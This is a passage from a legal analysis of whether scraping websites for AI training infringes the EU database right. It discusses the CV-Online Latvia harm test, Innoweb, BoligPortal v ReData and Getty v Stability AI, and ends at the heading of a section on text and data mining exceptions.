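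A site whose contents change quickly is different. If a job board replaces all its advertisements every month, a crawler that copies a random 2% of them each month always has about 2% of everything the board has published. Such sampling resembles William Hill's use of the racing data. A crawler that downloads every new advertisement and nothing else will soon have everything on the site, even if each visit adds very little. Crawling only for changes saves bandwidth, but under Article 7(5) it is riskier than repeated sampling.

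Many crawlers don't need to be judged under Article 7(5). The search engine in *CV-Online Latvia* regularly indexed job sites and kept a copy on its own servers. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated this as a transfer of a substantial part of the databases' contents, which falls under Article 7(1), subject to the harm test. Article 7(1) may also apply to a developer that combines several archives. If each monthly archive held a random 2% of the portal's listings, a developer that downloaded 104 archives together, the number Ai2 used for Olmo 3, would obtain about 88% of the listings. The share would be lower if the crawler tended to return to the same pages. Either way, the developer would have taken the combined share in a single operation, so the portal would not have to prove that the developer took listings repeatedly.

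### What lawful users may take

Article 8(1) allows lawful users of a publicly available database to take insubstantial parts of it "for any purposes whatsoever", which would include AI training. If a user has permission to use only part of the database, the rule covers only that part.

The database right doesn't cover isolated takings of insubstantial parts, so Article 8(1) matters mainly because contracts cannot override it. If the portal's terms of use prohibited copying any listing for AI training, the portal could not enforce that prohibition against a lawful user who took a random 2%. A ban on automated access is harder to assess. The portal could argue that the ban restricts only the method, because users can still copy listings by hand. A developer could reply that copying 20,000 listings by hand is impractical, so the ban effectively prohibits taking them.

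The Directive doesn't define a lawful user. Recital 34 refers to a user to whom the rightholder has chosen to make the database available, and who may use it in the way set out in their agreement. On an open website, this could include every visitor. But if the site's owner has told crawlers to stay away, the owner could argue that the database was never made available to them. If a court agreed, the crawler's operator would lose the protection of Article 8 against contract terms. The operator would not automatically infringe the database right, because the crawler would still have taken only an insubstantial part.

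Lawful users also have obligations. Article 8(2) bars them from acts that conflict with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably prejudice the maker's legitimate interests. Article 8(3) bars them from prejudicing anyone who holds copyright in the contents, such as the photographers whose pictures appear in the listings.

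## How much harm must the taking do?

Under *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), copying a substantial part of a protected database infringes the right only if it puts the maker's investment at risk. Article 7 of the Directive doesn't mention this harm test. The Court of Justice developed it in cases about search engines and left national courts to decide how much harm is enough and how a maker can prove it.

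### Innoweb and the parasitic product

The Dutch company Innoweb ran Gaspedaal, a search engine for car advertisements. When a visitor entered a query, Gaspedaal passed it on in real time to the search forms of several car websites and showed the results together. Wegener, which owned one of those websites, sued.

Wegener won in *Innoweb v Wegener* (2013). The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Gaspedaal re-utilised the whole or a substantial part of Wegener's database by letting any number of people search its contents through a route Wegener had not provided. In a later summary of the case, the Court explained that users no longer needed Wegener's homepage or search form, which deprived Wegener of income it needed to recover its investment. The service therefore came close to a "parasitical competing product", a phrase from recital 42 of the Directive.

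The Court inferred this loss from the way Gaspedaal worked. It did not ask Wegener for evidence that visits or revenue had fallen, or make such a loss a separate condition for the Dutch court to check.

### A job board and its uninvited search engine

CV-Online, a Latvian company, runs the job board cv.lv. Melons, also Latvian, ran kurdarbs.lv, a search engine that covered several job boards. Its results showed a few details of each job and a link to the full advertisement on the original site. The details came from meta tags, code that visitors don't see but that helps search engines index a page. CV-Online had added tags for the job title, employer, place of work and date.

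According to the Supreme Court of Latvia's *Būtisks ieguldījums datubāzes satura iegūšanā, pārbaudē un noformēšanā* (2024), the judgment that ended the dispute, CV-Online said it had repeatedly blocked Melons' internet address and Melons had always found a way around the block. CV-Online sued for infringement of its database right and won at first instance in January 2019. Melons appealed, arguing that it did not transmit anything in real time, that the tags were not part of the database, and that CV-Online had added them so that search engines would display the information.

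The appeal court in Riga asked the Court of Justice whether linking to the job board was re-utilisation and whether displaying the tags was extraction. The Court of Justice reformulated these narrow questions. It regarded the links and tags as "merely external manifestations, of secondary importance" of what Melons was doing, which was copying whole job boards to its own servers and letting people search the copies. The Court instead considered whether a specialised search engine that does this extracts and re-utilises the database, and whether the maker can prohibit it. The judgment is therefore relevant to anyone who copies a database, even if they never link to it or show its tags.

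The Court found that Melons extracted the job boards' contents by copying them to its servers, and re-utilised them by letting the public search the copies through its own form. Unlike Gaspedaal, Melons' engine did not use the job boards' search forms, but it still gave people access to the whole database by a route that CV-Online had not provided.

### The Court's reasoning on harm

Under the approach in *Innoweb*, these findings might have been enough for CV-Online to win. But the Court added in paragraph 37 of its *CV-Online* judgment that Article 7(1) prohibits the two acts only if they "have the effect of depriving" the maker of income that would let it recover the cost of its investment. In paragraph 38, it treated this as a separate step in the analysis.

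The Court based the condition on recital 42 and on its own judgment in the 2004 racing case. Under recital 42, the right covers acts that "harm the investment" and applies to anyone who causes "significant detriment" to it, not only to makers of parasitic competing products. The Court treated this damage as something that has to be established, though one could also read the recital as explaining why makers can sue people who aren't competitors, on the assumption that taking a substantial part always does significant damage. In paragraph 40, the Court gives the service in *Innoweb* as an example of an activity that creates the necessary risk.

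In paragraph 41, the Court then called for a fair balance between the maker's interest in recovering its investment and the interests of users and competitors in getting access to the information and creating innovative products from it. In paragraph 42, it spoke favourably of services like Melons' because they make information easier to search, help competition and make offers and prices more transparent. It also pointed out that such services advance the purpose of the database right itself.

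To strike this balance, the Court of Justice made the risk that the maker will not recover its investment the "main criterion" (paragraph 44). The Latvian court therefore had to check whether CV-Online had made a substantial investment and whether Melons' acts put recovery of that investment at risk (paragraph 46). In its formal answer, the Court specified that the investment must be one that the maker would recover "through the normal operation of the database" (paragraph 47). Competition law continues to apply separately (paragraph 45).

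Much of this reasoning came from the Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar. According to the Latvian judgment, he observed that Melons' engine replaced only CV-Online's search form. Job seekers still had to visit cv.lv to read a full advertisement and apply, so he did not think the site had become less effective for employers. The Court of Justice did not adopt this conclusion and left the assessment to the Latvian court.

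### What the wording leaves open

In paragraph 37 of the judgment, the Court refers to an effect on the maker's income, but in paragraphs 44 and 47 it refers to a risk. The difference matters when somebody has only just copied a database, because a maker that had to show an effect might have to wait until its revenue fell, whereas it could sue at once if a risk were enough. A risk is probably enough, because the Court used that word in its formal answer, but it did not explain how likely the loss must be.

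It is also unclear how large the loss must be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job board spends €1,000,000 a year on collecting and checking advertisements and earns €1,200,000 from them. A search engine that costs the board €300,000 a year clearly endangers its investment, because the board no longer covers its spending. A search engine that costs it €50,000 is harder to judge. The board still recovers everything it spent, so on a literal reading of paragraph 47 there is no risk. But that reading would give a struggling maker more protection than a successful one against the same copying. It seems more sensible to ask whether the board has lost a significant share of the income that pays for the database, which is also closer to recital 42. Here the share is about 4%, and the Court gave no figure for what is significant.

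A "main" criterion need not be the only one. The benefits to users and competitors could count separately, so that a very useful service might be lawful even if it caused some harm, or they could only explain why the Court requires harm at all. Paragraph 41 supports the first reading because it calls for a balance, which means weighing something against the harm.

Proof of harm is probably required for other kinds of copying too, even though the formal answer mentions only specialised search engines. Paragraph 39 derives the condition from Article 7(1) and recital 42, and neither is limited to search engines.

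### Husovec and Derclaye's reading

In *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis right’s infringement* (Wolters Kluwer), the legal scholars Husovec and Derclaye call the judgment a significant shift and read the condition as applying to all extraction and re-utilisation. The Court had tended to interpret the right broadly, apart from its restrictive definition of "obtaining" in 2004. Husovec had criticised this broad interpretation after *Innoweb*. Of the eleven cases on the right, only the racing case had cited recital 42's words about significant detriment, and those words had mattered less there.

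They think the judgment mainly stops makers from relying on the right where copying poses little risk to them and greatly benefits everyone else. Their examples are journalists' socially important reuse of public data and very innovative products that greatly benefit consumers. If the risk is high, they expect the maker to win even against a very useful product, and competition law would have to deal with any abuse. Parasitic products that add little would remain unlawful, as in *Innoweb*.

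They don't discuss copying that has little risk and little benefit, such as a hobbyist's private copy of a job board. Since risk is the main criterion, such copying should normally be lawful too. The database maker would still have to identify a loss, though it could object that there is nothing to weigh against its interests.

Husovec and Derclaye welcome the judgment, but they expect makers to find infringement harder to prove. A maker already had to show that the defendant had taken a substantial part of its investment, and must now also produce evidence of significant detriment or a risk of it. They also think that paragraph 41 allows courts to consider freedom of expression and information when deciding whether there is an infringement.

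### How CV-Online lost

The case then returned to Riga, where the appeal court rejected the claim in February 2022. It held that CV-Online had not proved a substantial investment and that Melons had not put any investment at risk. In June 2024 the Supreme Court of Latvia upheld the result, but only on the second ground.

On investment, CV-Online had put the average cost of its database at about €116,000 a month, including €78,000 for 26 employees and €20,000 for marketing. The appeal court had relied mainly on the company's standard contract, under which employers enter their own advertisements in an online form and are responsible for their accuracy. The Supreme Court found this approach too narrow. A maker can invest in obtaining data even when other people type it in, for example by developing the entry software or telling potential contributors about the database. Courts also must not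 set the required investment so high that protection becomes rare. This reasoning could help other websites whose users supply the contents, such as question-and-answer forums, although courts outside Latvia don't have to follow it.

To prove harm, CV-Online relied largely on statistics about its visitors. About 4.5% of them came from Melons' site. These visitors stayed for around two and a half minutes and viewed 2.9 pages on average, while people who went directly to cv.lv stayed for about five minutes and viewed 5.2 pages. More than half of the visitors from Melons left after a single page. CV-Online argued that employers would lose interest in a site that people used less. It also feared for its reputation, because Melons showed ads from CV-Online's clients next to ads from a general classifieds site and the state employment agency.

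The appeal court instead attributed the short visits to Melons' links, which take people directly to the advertisement they want, in fewer steps and less time. Employers also paid CV-Online a fixed fee to publish an advertisement, however many people viewed it. As for reputation, CV-Online ran its own search engine, visidarbi.lv, which displayed its advertisements together with those from the same two sources. CV-Online replied that it had the owners' agreement and could withdraw its own advertisements at any time. The appeal court concluded that CV-Online really wanted to remove a competitor to visidarbi.lv, which is not a purpose of the database right.

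The Supreme Court then held that not every negative effect on a maker's income justifies prohibiting a search engine. A court has to weigh the effect against the legitimate interests of users and competitors. A maker may rely on a future loss, but the risk has to be sufficiently credible and not merely hypothetical. The maker also has the burden of proof. CV-Online had mentioned income from advertising and extra services, such as moving a vacancy up the search results, but it hadn't shown how much it earned from them or how Melons threatened that income.

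The argument about fixed fees is not very convincing by itself. Employers pay a job board to reach job seekers, so a board that loses visitors will eventually have to charge less. The Supreme Court accepted this in general, but found no evidence that cv.lv had lost visitors or was likely to.

That evidence would have been difficult to collect. CV-Online argued that some people could see the job title, employer and location on Melons' site and decide not to visit cv.lv. Its statistics covered only the people who clicked through. To estimate how many did not, CV-Online would have needed something like a survey, Melons' records, or a comparison of its traffic before and after the search engine appeared. The Supreme Court also reviewed the lower court's factual findings only for obvious errors. The judgment is therefore better understood as a ruling on weak evidence than as proof that such search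 engines are harmless.

CV-Online also argued that Melons had broken the website's terms of use. The Supreme Court treated this as a separate claim, which CV-Online had not made at the start of the case. A database maker that expects difficulty proving harm would do well to include a contract claim from the start, if it can show that the scraper accepted the terms.

### A different market in Lithuania

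Two Lithuanian courts applied the harm test to carVertical, which is not a search engine but a seller of reports on the history of used cars. The car advertising site autoplius.lt had sued carVertical for using the site's data. Walless' *carVertical court victory*, a note by the law firm that represented carVertical, reports that the Vilnius court required reasonable proof of an adverse effect on the investment, and that a possible minor fall in revenue was not enough. The same court held that database makers cannot block the reuse of insubstantial parts, so carVertical may have had a second defence.

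The Lithuanian Court of Appeal also ruled for carVertical, according to Walless' *carVertical win*. The court noted that autoplius.lt sells advertising space while carVertical sells reports to car buyers, and that autoplius.lt had not proved a risk to its investment. The difference between the markets is good evidence that carVertical wasn't taking customers from the site. But it can't be a complete defence, because recital 42 covers any user who causes significant detriment, whether or not they compete with the database's maker. If sellers stopped advertising on autoplius.lt because their cars' details appeared in history reports, the site could lose money even though carVertical is in another market.

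### Cases where harm receives little attention

Harm is much easier to show against a direct competitor that takes a maker's customers. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nytt om immaterialrett*, describes a Danish judgment of October 2025 about former managers of a solar panel company who took its database of about 235 potential customers to their new firm. More than 30 of these later became the new firm's customers. The court held that the database was protected because of the work that went into it. It considered the lost customers under marketing law rather than as part of a harm test, but they are the kind of concrete evidence that CV-Online lacked.

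In other cases, the claim fails before harm becomes relevant. The tractor-parts webshop Tracpartz, for example, could not prove a substantial investment, so it would have lost however much its competitor had harmed it. Courts have also had few cases in which to develop the test. Legal proceedings on databases are not numerous, as Becker and Jeunink (2024) remark in *Top 40 charts protected by database?*, an article about the Dutch Top 40 Foundation's claim to a database right in its music charts.

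### BoligPortal v ReData

A Danish dispute is closer to scraping for AI, because the defendant collected data automatically over several years and also relied on an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data. BoligPortal runs a large rental housing website. ReData combines property data from public registers and other sources and sells market overviews to professionals. From January 2023, ReData scraped eight pieces of information about BoligPortal's listings every day, including the location, rent, floor area, number of rooms and energy label, and used them on its platform OneDoor.

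BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData* explains how BoligPortal proved the copying. BoligPortal published twelve advertisements with invented details, which no public register could have supplied, and soon found the same details on ReData's platform.

In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court accepted that BoligPortal had made a substantial investment. Landlords enter the information themselves, but BoligPortal checks it automatically against public registers, and its staff phone landlords to confirm it. The court also took into account what BoligPortal spent on its software, marketing and presentation. The court had too little evidence to decide whether ReData had taken a substantial part by volume, but it found the part qualitatively substantial because the eight items were central to the listings and BoligPortal had invested heavily in collecting, checking and presenting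 them.

Neither Goldschmieding nor BDK Advokati mentions a finding that the scraping put BoligPortal's investment at risk. The court did find that ReData had unfairly exploited BoligPortal's work, contrary to the Danish Marketing Practices Act. But that finding does not meet the harm test, because it concerns ReData's gain rather than BoligPortal's potential loss. People looking for a flat would presumably still use BoligPortal, and landlords would still need to advertise there. Under the Latvian approach, BoligPortal would have had to explain how ReData's market overviews could reduce its income, for example by competing with data products of its own.

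The court prohibited further scraping and any use of the scraped data. HLC's *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court)* explains that the court refused to order ReData to delete the data it already had because the injunction was only preliminary.

ReData also relied on the Danish version of the TDM exception, which does not apply if the maker has opted out in an appropriate way. From August 2024, BoligPortal's website had linked to a data and privacy policy that banned scraping and data mining. ReData argued that BoligPortal should have used robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages they may visit. BoligPortal replied that it needed to know a scraper's name to exclude it this way, and that it had not known about ReData's scraper. The court accepted the policy as a valid opt-out because it was written in HTML, the standard code of web pages,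 which software can read.

The Danish Eastern High Court disagreed in May 2026 and lifted the injunction. According to HLC's *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, the court held that software must be able to interpret an opt-out, not only capture its text, so that ordinary scraping programs recognise it and leave the content alone. BoligPortal's policy did not meet this standard, so the exception protected ReData. On that reasoning, ReData could win even if its scraping had harmed BoligPortal's investment. HLC lists a further appeal as pending.

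## Would scraping for AI training do that harm?

Copying a protected website to train an AI model probably doesn't put the maker's investment at risk if nothing from the site later reaches the public. The risk is greater if the model reproduces entries from the site, or if a chatbot answers questions that people would otherwise have visited the site to answer. The Court of Justice has not yet applied the harm test to AI training, so both sides must argue from cases about search engines. This section considers only harm, so it assumes that the maker holds a database right in the site, that the developer copied a substantial part of it in the EU, and that no exception permits the copying.

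### What a website could lose

The most obvious loss is fewer visits. A site that sells advertising earns less when people read a chatbot's answer instead of opening the page, and one that sells subscriptions may find it harder to keep customers. Kitson (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, reports that traffic to online media has dwindled as chatbots' news summaries increasingly replace traditional search results. That evidence concerns news sites in general, but under the Latvian Supreme Court's approach, a database maker would need evidence about its own site.

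Even the leading legal analysis, Advocate General Szpunar's November 2026 opinion in *Like Company v Google*, relies on few measurements. The case concerns a chatbot's use of press articles. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, checked the opinion's sources. Of its 239 points, 34 make claims about the market, and 18 of those cite nothing. Only one cites a figure, a marketing website's statistic about searches that end without a click, which Google disputes. Schrepel doesn't conclude that these claims are wrong, and several are standard economics. But they do little to help a court decide how many visitors a particular database has lost. Szpunar also thought that chatbot answers might sometimes complement the press rather than replace it.

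A site can also argue that nobody will buy a licence for something they can copy for free. According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Gould's *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (2026) describes a licensing deal that Getty Images announced with OpenAI in June 2026. But it is a display agreement, so it is better evidence of what AI companies will pay to show content to users than of what they will pay to train on it.

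The remaining loss is the cost of serving crawlers. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl took an average of about 53 pages per host over two weeks, which costs a typical site almost nothing. But a crawler may take millions of pages from a large database, and Common Crawl is only one of many crawlers. A site that had to buy extra servers could prove that expense from its invoices.

Server costs don't fit the harm test well, though. In *CV-Online* the Court referred to the maker's lost income, whereas crawlers increase its expenses. A court might still count them, because higher running costs leave the maker less money to recover its investment. But the load depends on the number of requests, not on how much of the database the developer keeps. A badly written crawler that loads one page 100,000 times burdens the server but extracts only that page, while a developer that downloads the whole site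 from someone else's archive extracts everything without contacting the server.

### Why a training copy might do no harm

The developer can point out that the public has no access to a training corpus on a private server. People can't use it to search for a car or a job, as they could with Gaspedaal and Melons' engine, so the copy alone doesn't take visitors from the site.

The developer can add that a model learns patterns and doesn't serve entries. The English case between Getty and Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, gives this some support. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* records the judge's finding that the model does not store or reproduce the copyright works and never has. But that finding covers only one image model. Models sometimes memorise training items and produce near-copies of them, and the law firm Taylor Wessing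 (2025) notes that the experts in the case disagreed about how likely this was. A language model can also harm a database without copying any wording, because someone who wants to know a price needs only the number.

Finally, *CV-Online* calls for a balance that takes account of competitors who create innovative products. A model that helps employers write better job advertisements is a new product that a job board may not offer, and it doesn't replace the board. A chatbot that lists the board's vacancies may be technically new, but it meets the same need as the board. Developers can't rely on the Court's favourable remarks about search engines like Melons' if their chatbot makes visiting the board unnecessary.

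### Is a lost licence fee real harm?

Suppose a job board says it lost €20,000 because a developer copied its advertisements without buying a licence. The developer owed that fee only if the copying infringed the database right, which requires harm to the board's investment. The board therefore can't count the unpaid fee as that harm without assuming the infringement it needs to prove.

Counting an unpaid licence fee as harm would also make the harm test pointless, because every database maker could meet it whenever someone copied without permission. Melons could have paid CV-Online for a licence, but the Court of Justice did not treat the missing payment as enough to show harm. A purely hypothetical fee therefore probably doesn't count.

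American courts face a similar problem in copyright cases. The fair use defence depends partly on harm to the market for the original work, and courts must decide whether that market includes licences. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against an AI company that had copied Thomson Reuters material to build its training data. The ruling offers only limited guidance for Europe, because market harm is just one of several factors in fair use.

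Some lost licence income is real, however. Developers may pay for more than legal permission, such as a login or a clean, regularly updated feed. If the maker of a price database has sold such feeds for years and a customer cancels because it has started scraping the same data, the maker can compare its income before and after the cancellation without assuming that anyone owed it money.

A sensible test would be whether the maker earned such income, or had a credible prospect of earning it, independently of its claim in the lawsuit. This fits the Court's reference to recovering the investment through the database's "normal operation". Existing contracts and cancelled renewals would be good evidence. Deals between other companies are weaker evidence, because the buyer may be paying mainly for copyright or to avoid being sued.

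A site that has never sold a licence might still have a case, because the lack of a sale may reflect weak bargaining power rather than worthless data. Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, as both Szpunar and Schrepel note. A publisher that blocks them may lose its place in the search results that bring most of its readers, while Google can use another publisher's articles. For this reason, Schrepel disagrees with Szpunar, who considers press publishers to be in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. The site would still have to show that a buyer was likely. Szpunar expected individual licensing to involve considerable transaction costs, which for a small site could exceed the fee.

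### Can a chatbot's harm count against the earlier copying?

The harm may come long after the copying. A developer might scrape a site in 2026, finish training in 2027 and release a chatbot that costs the site visitors in 2028. Lawyers often treat the material that goes into a model and the answers that come out as separate legal questions. After the hearing in *Like Company*, Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, questioned whether that separation would last and called Szpunar's line of questioning problematic. Under the database right, the two questions can't be entirely separate, because the harm test concerns the consequences of the extraction, which happens at the start.

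If a risk is enough for infringement, as the Court's formal answer suggests, the maker doesn't have to wait until 2028. A developer that copies a price database to build a service that answers price questions creates a risk as soon as it copies the data. The same copy creates almost no risk if the developer only wants to study how people write product descriptions. The developer's purpose is therefore good evidence of what harm is likely, though it doesn't affect whether the developer has extracted the data. The Court hasn't explained what happens if a developer makes a harmless copy and later finds a harmful use for it.

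The developer can also argue that the site would probably have lost the same visitors even if its pages had been left out of the training data. A chatbot trained without one recipe site could still explain how to make pancakes. This argument works against almost every ordinary website, even if the websites together made the chatbot possible. If courts accepted it without qualification, thousands of sites could lose visitors and none of them could sue. A court could instead ask whether the copying contributed materially to the loss, but *CV-Online* doesn't deal with harm from many sources. The maker of a unique database is in a better position, because the chatbot could not have answered without that data.

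A chatbot that retrieves live pages to answer a question can keep visitors away from a site even if the chatbot's developer never used the site for training. The database maker should therefore challenge the retrieval itself. That is difficult because two or three pages are normally an insubstantial part of a database. *Innoweb* may help if the chatbot works like Gaspedaal and passes every question to the site's own search form. The comparison is much weaker if the chatbot opens a couple of pages it found through a general search engine.

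### Three invented websites

The following examples use invented figures.

- **Price database.** It publishes prices of used farm machinery. It has 2,000 subscribers who pay €1,000 a year and ten companies that pay €30,000 a year for a bulk feed, so it earns €2.3 million. It spends €1.6 million a year on collecting and checking prices.
- **Job board.** It earns €1.2 million a year from advertising on 24 million visits, or €0.05 per visit. It spends €1 million on collecting and checking vacancies.
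- **Forum.** It earns €300,000 a year from donations and advertising, and spends €250,000 on staff who check and organise answers. Its users publish their posts under an open licence that lets anyone copy them if they credit the source.

| Site | Training alone | Model reproduces entries | Chatbot retrieves live pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price database | Harm possible | Harm likely if the prices are still useful | Harm very likely if non-subscribers get the prices |
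| Job board | Harm very unlikely | Harm unlikely, because vacancies expire | Harm possible, depending on lost visits |
| Forum | Harm very unlikely | Harm possible but hard to prove | Harm possible if users don't follow the links |

**The price database** is the only one of the three with a realistic claim against training alone. If a developer would have bought the bulk feed but scraped the site instead, the maker loses €30,000, or about 1.3% of its income, which is probably too little to support a claim. The maker could lose more if subscribers used the model instead of the database. A model trained on enough sales records can estimate the value of a ten-year-old tractor without repeating any entry, and some subscribers want only an estimate. This weakens the developer's argument that learning patterns is harmless.

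If the model also repeats actual prices and 400 subscribers cancel, the maker loses €400,000, or about 17% of its income. It still earns €1.9 million, more than it spends, so on the most literal reading of *CV-Online* it recovers its investment. On the more sensible reading, which is based on the share of income lost, this is significant harm. The age of the data matters too, since a dealer who needs this month's prices won't cancel because a model has last year's.

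The clearest case of harm would be a chatbot that used one subscriber's account to give current prices to everybody, because it would sell or give away what the site charges for. It is different if a subscriber asks an AI assistant to look up a price for their own use, because the site has already received that person's €1,000.

**The job board** would lose little from training, because a model that learned from January's vacancies doesn't help someone looking for work in June. Live retrieval is a more serious threat. If a chatbot answers questions that would otherwise have led to 10% of the board's visits, and half of those users still click through to apply, the board loses 1.2 million visits and €60,000, or 5% of its income. CV-Online had a weaker argument because employers paid it a fixed fee, whereas each lost visit reduces the board's advertising revenue.

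The board could collect better evidence than CV-Online did by blocking the chatbot from a random half of its vacancies for a month and comparing visits to the two halves. This would help to count the people who read the chatbot's answer and never clicked. The experiment would be unreliable with Google's bots, since blocking them might also remove the vacancies from search results.

**The forum's** operator first has to check whether it has licensed its database right, because the users' licence covers only their copyright in the posts. If it has, a developer that follows the licence conditions doesn't infringe the right, and harm is irrelevant. If it hasn't, or if the developer ignores the requirement to credit the source, the operator can try to prove harm. It can't claim lost sales of content that it lets everyone copy for free, although it might have sold a convenient bulk feed.

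The forum operator's main worry is that people will ask a chatbot instead of visiting, so that advertising income falls and volunteers stop writing answers. Live retrieval could help the forum if the chatbot gives prominent links that people follow. If a model repeats answers without links, the forum gets nothing, but the operator would struggle to show that the use of its posts caused a drop in visits when similar answers exist all over the web. Only the operator's loss counts, so the volunteers' effort, which may be the most valuable part of the site, is excluded because the operator did not pay for it.

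### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images has already invoked the database right against AI training, although under British law. It sued Stability AI in the High Court in London in January 2023. The United Kingdom wrote the Directive into national law in 1997 and kept its own version of the right after leaving the EU. *CV-Online* came too late to bind English courts, so the High Court might not have applied the harm test even if it had fully decided the database claim.

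According to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Getty claimed that Stability had trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on 12 million photographs, videos and illustrations from Getty's websites, including 7.3 million copyright works, and the second version on 7.5 million, including 4.4 million copyright works. The database right could have helped Getty with the millions of other items, because a database's maker doesn't need copyright in its contents. Stability replied that Getty had invested too little in its image library, that the library's owner did not qualify for the right, and that no training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

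Stability tried to end the training claim before trial on that last ground. The judge saw strong support for Stability's position but refused because the evidence had gaps and inconsistencies and some of the company's staff and contractors worked in Britain. According to Taylor Wessing, Getty then struggled to prove the claim because it had to rely on documents held by Stability, which it received in November 2024, only seven months before trial. Getty did not ask for permission to make its allegations more specific until about two months before trial, which was largely too late. Stability's witnesses testified that the training had taken place on cloud servers outside Britain and that British computers would not have been powerful enough.

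Getty dropped its copyright claim about training in its closing submissions in June 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes Getty's explanation that no Stability witness could describe the training process from start to finish and that the evidence placed the training "outside the jurisdiction". Getty also dropped its claim about the model's output because Stability had blocked the prompts Getty complained about. It dropped the database claim too, describing it as "inherently linked" to these copyright claims.

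The judgment of 4 November 2025 therefore didn't decide whether the database right protected Getty's library, whether Stability had taken a substantial part of it, or whether training in Britain would have infringed the right. The judge later dismissed the abandoned claims. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that she required the order to make clear that the court had not ruled on the main copyright claim. It would be wrong to cite the case as a ruling that AI training is lawful.

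Getty did pursue a claim for secondary copyright infringement, arguing that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge rejected this because the model contained no copies of Getty's works. She gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal can't revive the database claim because it concerns the meaning of "infringing copy". The Directive also has no separate rule against importing infringing copies, and a database maker would have to show that supplying the model made a substantial part of the database available to the public.

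### Proving what a corpus contains

Getty, a large company with expensive lawyers, could not establish how Stability had trained its model. Taylor Wessing attributes part of the difficulty to Stability's poor records and to the number of datasets and groups involved. The owner of a small website would find this even harder.

The same problem has arisen in *Like Company*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The publisher's example of a Gemini answer could not supply that evidence. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that somebody had asked Gemini to summarise an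 article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The answer described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned. An answer like this doesn't show whether the chatbot learned something in training, fetched it from the web or invented it.

Under the database right, storing the pages is already extraction, so the database's maker doesn't need to prove that the data influenced the model. If the crawler identified itself, the site's server logs may be enough to show how many pages the developer copied. Harm is harder to prove, because it usually depends on what the developer did after copying the pages.

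Logs are much less useful if the developer got the pages from an archive. They record Common Crawl's visit, and Common Crawl's public index lists which of the site's pages are in the archive, but neither shows who downloaded the archive. A developer may admit to using it, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. If the developer admits only to using a filtered dataset, the database maker has to find out which of its pages remained after filtering.

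A database maker can plant false entries to detect copying, as BoligPortal did. If a chatbot repeats one, somebody has probably copied the site, but the maker would still have to rule out live retrieval, for example by testing the model without web access. The maker learns little if the chatbot doesn't repeat the entry, since the developer may have filtered it out or the model may not have memorised it. The public summary of training content that EU law requires from developers of general-purpose models may help the maker begin an investigation.

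### Training outside Europe

Even if a database maker has perfect records, the copying may have taken place somewhere its right doesn't apply. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012). Football organisers in England and Scotland had a database of goals, cards and substitutions that freelancers recorded at matches. They accused Sportradar, a German company, of copying it and sending the data to people in the United Kingdom through links on betting websites. Sportradar said that it had generated its data independently, and that in any case sending data takes place only in the country it is sent from.

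The Court rejected this argument about location. It explained that the Directive harmonises national rights rather than creating a single EU-wide right, so a maker can enforce a country's database right only against acts in that country. Re-utilisation takes place at least in the country where the recipients are, if the sender intended to target the public there. It isn't enough that people there can open the website. Evidence of targeting could include the subject of the data, such as English football matches, or contracts with betting companies that Sportradar knew were serving British customers.

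This test works for a public service but not for a private training copy, which has no public to target. The Court did not say where extraction takes place. Suppose a crawler on a server in Virginia copies a job board from a server in Riga. Since extraction happens when the contents are stored on another medium, it seems to have taken place in Virginia, where Latvia's database right doesn't apply. The job board could reply that a transfer involves both servers, and that the Court accepted in *Sportradar* that one act of re-utilisation can involve operations in several countries. But if the location of the original server were decisive, protection would depend on where a site rented its hosting. The place of storage therefore seems more likely to decide the question, although that would let a European developer avoid the right by renting American computers.

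The judgment in *Like Company* may not settle this. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, considers whether EU law can protect against "acts of LLM training carried out outside the European Union" (an LLM is a large language model), but he regards that part of the opinion as hypothetical and warns that some of his views there are provisional. The passage also concerns copyright and related rights. If the Court follows his advice, it won't answer the training questions. He is clearer about the chatbot's answers, and considers that the press publishers' right can apply to them without breaching the principle that such rights are territorial.

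The maker of a European database would therefore find it easier to challenge the finished service than training done abroad. A chatbot service that sells subscriptions to Latvians and answers questions about Latvian jobs targets Latvia wherever its servers are. The job board would still have to show that the chatbot's answers make a substantial part of its database available to the public in Latvia and put its investment in the database at risk.

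## Do the text and data mining exceptions permit the scraping anyway?

In most cases they do, unless the maker has opted out. EU law has two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), one for scientific research and one open to anyone. Where either applies, a developer may extract a substantial part of a protected database without permission, even if this puts the maker's investment at risk. Neither exception lets a developer publish the copies, and lawyers still disagree about whether training a generative model counts as TDM.

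### Who may use the exceptions, and on what terms

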